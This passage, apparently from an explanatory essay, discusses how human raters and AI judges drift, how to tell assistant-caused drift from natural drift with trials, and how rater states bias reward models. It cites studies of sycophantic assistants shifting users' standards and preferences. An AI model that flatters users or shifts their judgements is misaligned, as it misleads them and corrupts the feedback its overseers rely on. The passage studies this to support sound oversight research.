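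To detect joint drift, both the people and the judge would have to assess old explanations again, without seeing the earlier labels.

| Raters' verdicts on old items | AI judge's verdicts on old items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Same as before | Any change in the pass rate comes from the new explanations |
| Same as before | Changed | The AI judge has drifted |
| Changed | Same as before | The raters have drifted |
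| Changed | Changed in the same way | Both have drifted, and agreement can stay high |

Netflix already has suitable items in its benchmark, which held about 900 labelled explanations when the online experiments began. If 30 of the 300 weekly explanations came from the benchmark, three raters would produce 90 repeat labels a week. About half the benchmark items are failures, so the standard error of the weekly failure rate would be about 5 percentage points. If the rate at which raters reject these items fell by 5 percentage points and stayed there, the cumulative sum would take about eight weeks to detect the change, which is longer than the five-week test.

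## Finding the cause of the drift and responding to it

Suppose raters used to give an old flattering reply an average of 5.0 out of 10 and now give it 5.6, a rise too large to be chance. The raters have changed, but the assistant may not have caused the change. Developers need to know the cause before they respond, because a correction that suits tired raters would erase what other raters had learned.

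| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The system | Compare its users with randomly chosen people who stay on a baseline system |
| The wider world | Look for the same change in the baseline group |
| Practice at rating | Compare experienced raters with new recruits |
| Fatigue | Repeat the anchor item early and late in a session, and again after a break |
| A new pool of raters | Measure the change only among people who rated both times |

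### New raters and missing ones

A change of raters can hide a change in what they rate. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI system that interviews job applicants by video. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews. One scored part of every batch, and another, who joined in May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first did. The raw average therefore rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the average adjusted for who did the scoring rose by 0.10.

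No single correction would have worked for every item, because the newcomer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter about delays but only 0.13 stricter about the structure of the conversation, and flagged fewer critical failures. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of each batch to two raters and having at least one rater work on every batch, so that developers can estimate how strict each rater is.

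If both reviewers had become more lenient together, the adjustment would have counted this as an improvement in the interviewer. Support tickets offered a check that didn't depend on the reviewers. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems.

To study the raters instead, a developer can have a fixed panel repeatedly judge the same anchor items. Repeated questioning might itself change the raters, an effect known as panel conditioning. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* reports little sign of it in Pew's national panel, but answering opinion surveys differs from rating chat replies, so adding some new recruits in each round would be a sensible check.

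Average ratings can also drift because users leave. If half of an assistant's users give a flattering reply 8 and the other half give it 4, the average is 6. If half of the low raters then quit, the average rises to 6.7, although nobody has changed their mind. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulated a similar problem with advertising on a streaming service. In the long run, the simulated adverts had almost no effect on clicks per remaining user, but they reduced total value because people had left.

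### Comparing users with a baseline group

Suppose a developer randomly assigns raters either to use a new assistant for six months or to stay on a baseline system. Everyone rates the same anchor item at the start and the end.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed raters | 5.0 | 5.6 | +0.6 |
| Unexposed raters | 5.0 | 5.2 | +0.2 |

The estimate of induced drift is

(5.6 − 5.0) − (5.2 − 5.0) = 0.4,

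if the two groups would otherwise have moved alike. The remaining 0.2 is natural drift, which here includes the effects of the news and of practice at rating.

Random assignment is the main reason to believe that the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares people who talked to an AI once with people who talked to one for a month. The odds of saying goodbye to the AI were about twice as high after a month, but the two groups came from separate studies, and people weren't randomly assigned between them. The paper therefore says that this comparison can't establish a cause.

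This kind of trial also has to be fairly large. The developer would need about 490 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 0.4, if the raters were as inconsistent as the Duke scientists who scored research ideas and each rated one anchor before and after.

What the unexposed group does in the meantime matters too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,400 American adults. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral assistant, while a fourth group had no AI and no task between the surveys. A difference between the fourth group and the others could come from thinking about one's problems 12 times rather than from using an AI. Comparing the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one avoids this problem, but it can't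 show effects that both assistants have.

Even a perfect trial shows only that the system caused a change, not whether the change was an improvement. To judge that, developers would need further evidence, such as whether ratings now track checkable facts more closely.

### Introducing the system at different times

If everyone will eventually get the new system, developers can randomly assign users different start dates and compare long-standing users with newcomers on the same day. Both groups have the same version and see the same news, so a difference between them comes from their past exposure to the system.

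In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how Google used this method to test whether people learn to ignore search adverts. Each day they drew a fresh random group of browsers that normally received the old version, gave them the new version for that day, and compared them with browsers that had received it throughout the trial. They also used a "post-period", in which both groups get the same version after the trial ends. Any remaining difference must come from what the groups experienced earlier. They found that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the adverts they had seen before.

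Anchor items partly serve the same purpose, since everyone judges the same reply. The post-period is more useful for signals such as hearts and clicks, which people give only to what the live system shows them.

With several starting dates, developers can combine many such comparisons. In simulations by Simionato and colleagues, combining them made the 95% intervals about half as wide as those from Google's daily comparison, and about a third as wide as those from the before-and-after calculation in the example above.

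Stopping a trial too early can make a passing reaction look like drift. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft trial in which a page announcing new features led to significantly fewer page views in the first week, but had no significant effect by the end of the third.

### Taking the system away

Many raters already use an assistant, so we may learn little about them from a trial that introduces one to new people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and a difference remained two weeks after the trial. People who had used ChatGPT for longer showed larger reductions.

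The trial measured loneliness and social contact rather than standards of judgement, but the same design would work with anchor items. If half of the exposed raters in the example stop using the assistant and their average falls from 5.6 to 5.2 while the others' average stays at 5.6, the assistant was probably keeping the ratings up. The raters who keep using it are needed for comparison, because otherwise the news or boredom with the anchor could explain the fall.

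If drift persists after a system is switched off, the system may still have caused it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it, probably because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, often those of conservative activists, which they keep following afterwards. However, the two groups had originally chosen their own feeds, so unmeasured differences between them may also contribute.

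An effect can also persist in the system rather than in the person. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by promoting clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign. The paper's favoured explanation is that the clips revealed an unmet demand for celebrity content, and the recommender learned to supply more of it. Anyone who looked only at later viewing might conclude that the campaign had changed people's tastes. Asking people to judge fixed items would help separate the two explanations.

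Existing follow-ups are also short. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* rechecked 47 people after 14–16 days and calls for studies over months or years.

### When the comparison group is not really unexposed

Spillover usually makes induced drift look smaller than it is. In the example, suppose 0.15 of the unexposed group's rise came from reading replies from the new assistant that friends had shared. Without the assistant, both groups would have risen by only 0.05, so its true effect on the exposed raters is 0.55. The comparison still gives 0.4.

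Suppose instead that the unexposed raters already use rival assistants, and that their ratings would have fallen by 0.1 with no assistant. The estimate of 0.4 correctly measures what this assistant adds compared with its rivals. Compared with using no assistant, the effect is 0.7, and a company that looked only at the smaller number could overlook a change caused by the whole industry.

Groups can also affect each other through training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) analyses trials in which two recommendation algorithms learn from the same pool of data. Clicks from users of the new algorithm help train the old one, so the trial alters the control group's recommendations. For a chat assistant, the baseline group would need a frozen model, or one that learns only from that group's users.

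Unexposed groups are becoming difficult to keep. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid software developers $50 an hour to work on tasks of their choice and randomly barred AI from some of them. More people than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that its estimate of how much AI speeds people up was probably too low. A study of drift could have the same problem if the people an assistant has changed most are the least willing to give it up.

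### How a passing state enters the reward model

A rater's mood or tiredness may pass by the next day, but the labels it influenced remain in the training data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a way to look for traces of that influence in finished models. It focuses on sustained strain, for example from reading disturbing material for long hours with little support, and hypothesises that strained raters favour replies that validate feelings immediately and put off advice.

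Suppose a fraction f of the comparisons come from raters whose altered state raises their probability of choosing a certain kind of reply by δ. The average probability in the data then rises by f·δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a reply that raters would otherwise have chosen 50% of the time wins 53% of comparisons. Under the noisily rational formula, this gives it an advantage of about 0.12 in the reward model's score.

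Training then multiplies the reply's odds by exp(0.12β). At β = 1 the odds rise by 13%, but at β = 10 they more than triple. If this reply and one other were equally likely before training, β = 10 would give them probabilities of 77% and 23%.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary tiredness if tired raters lean in one direction, say towards shorter replies. If tiredness only makes their choices more random, it favours neither reply but makes the learned differences between them smaller. Adding raters won't remove a consistent lean. Shared conditions also reduce the information a large workforce provides. With groups of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

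The audit measures models' replies rather than raters' feelings. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each for trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety cases. The auditor collects at least five replies to each prompt and measures features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings, how often it hedges, and how much it redirects the user to advice or other help. A planned pilot would compare three versions of one open model to check whether these measurements are reliable.

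The paper does not measure how much strain changes preferences or how strongly raters' states are correlated, and it does not test whether strain causes the pattern it describes. A model might be unusually warm because the company chose to design it that way. Only a developer with rater identities, timestamps and work histories could test the hypothesis directly, for instance by checking whether a rater's preferences shift during a session and recover after a break.

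### Choosing a response

In the illustrative trial, the anchor originally scored 5.0, would have scored 5.2 without the assistant, and now scores 5.6. Each response below treats these numbers differently.

| Response | Score used in training | Preserves the referent when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight or discard labels | 5.2, if developers remove exactly the induced part | The removed part comes from fatigue, a changed pool of raters or manipulation | Lock-in, if it removes what people learned |
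| Restore the earlier standard | 5.0 | People would still endorse that standard | Lock-in, because natural growth disappears too |
| Retrain on current judgements | 5.6 | People changed for good reasons | Ratifies an induced change |
| Reduce optimisation pressure | 5.6, with less effect on behaviour | Current judgements are roughly right but have errors that strong training would magnify | Leaves an induced change in place, and slows the response to good changes |
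| Ask people which judgement they endorse | Whichever they choose | They can compare both on the merits | Ratifies influence they can't recognise, or locks in an old view they repeat for consistency |

Discarding labels can change the judge as much as drift does. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Some of those annotators may have been careless, but others may have been reconsidering a hard question. Subtracting 0.4 from exposed raters' scores keeps everyone's labels, but 0.4 is an average for one reply. It would misrepresent a rater who hadn't changed, and it might be wrong for a different reply.

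Ordinary checks may not show whether the repair has worked. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that randomly reversing a tenth of the labels reduced a reward model's accuracy at predicting choices by only 0.9 percentage points.

Restoring the earlier standard is reasonable when so little time has passed that natural drift is close to zero. Over years, it would hold people to views they had outgrown. Retraining on current judgements can reinforce a change that the assistant caused. If the assistant made its users more generous towards flattery, for example, retraining would teach it to flatter more. Retraining suits a change that also appears in the baseline group, unless the same influence has reached that group.

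Lower optimisation pressure limits the damage while developers find out which standard is right. But the assistant would improve less in other respects, and users would go on talking to a model that may still be changing them.

Asking people about their old and new ratings seems to respect them most, but it requires them to judge their own earlier judgements well. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI replies and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the chosen one. People failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and many defended the reply they had rejected. Someone shown an old rating and a new one might likewise find reasons for either.

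Developers could reduce this problem by hiding which judgement is older and having people state their criteria before they see either. They would also have to show people accurate records, because in earlier experiments that Wu cites, showing people falsely reversed versions of their stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote. None of this helps with someone like the converted Bob, who would sincerely endorse his new outlook, so developers would still have to ask whether the change came about legitimately.

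The response should therefore depend on the cause. Developers can correct for tired or replaced raters, and they can update the system to follow changes in judgement that would have happened without it. When a trial shows that the system caused the drift, the safest course is to reduce the optimisation pressure and stop training on the affected ratings until people have had a chance to review them.

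### Deployed systems

Google's advertising system is the closest documented case. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, Google changed how it ranked adverts in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each one. It later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, because the trials had shown strong long-term effects on mobile users. Google measured a change that its own system had caused and then reduced the cause, which none of the five responses does directly. But it measured clicks on adverts, not judgements of quality, and the cut also benefited the business.

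AI developers have begun to help with related research. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long experiment, run with OpenAI, on how daily conversations with an AI change people's preferences. In earlier laboratory experiments, sharing feelings with an AI had made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers randomly assigned people in the month-long experiment to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations to compare the effects of different topics.

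None of these sources describes a developer that estimates how much its deployed AI assistant has changed users' standards and then adjusts the assistant's training to account for the change. A company could be doing this without publishing it.
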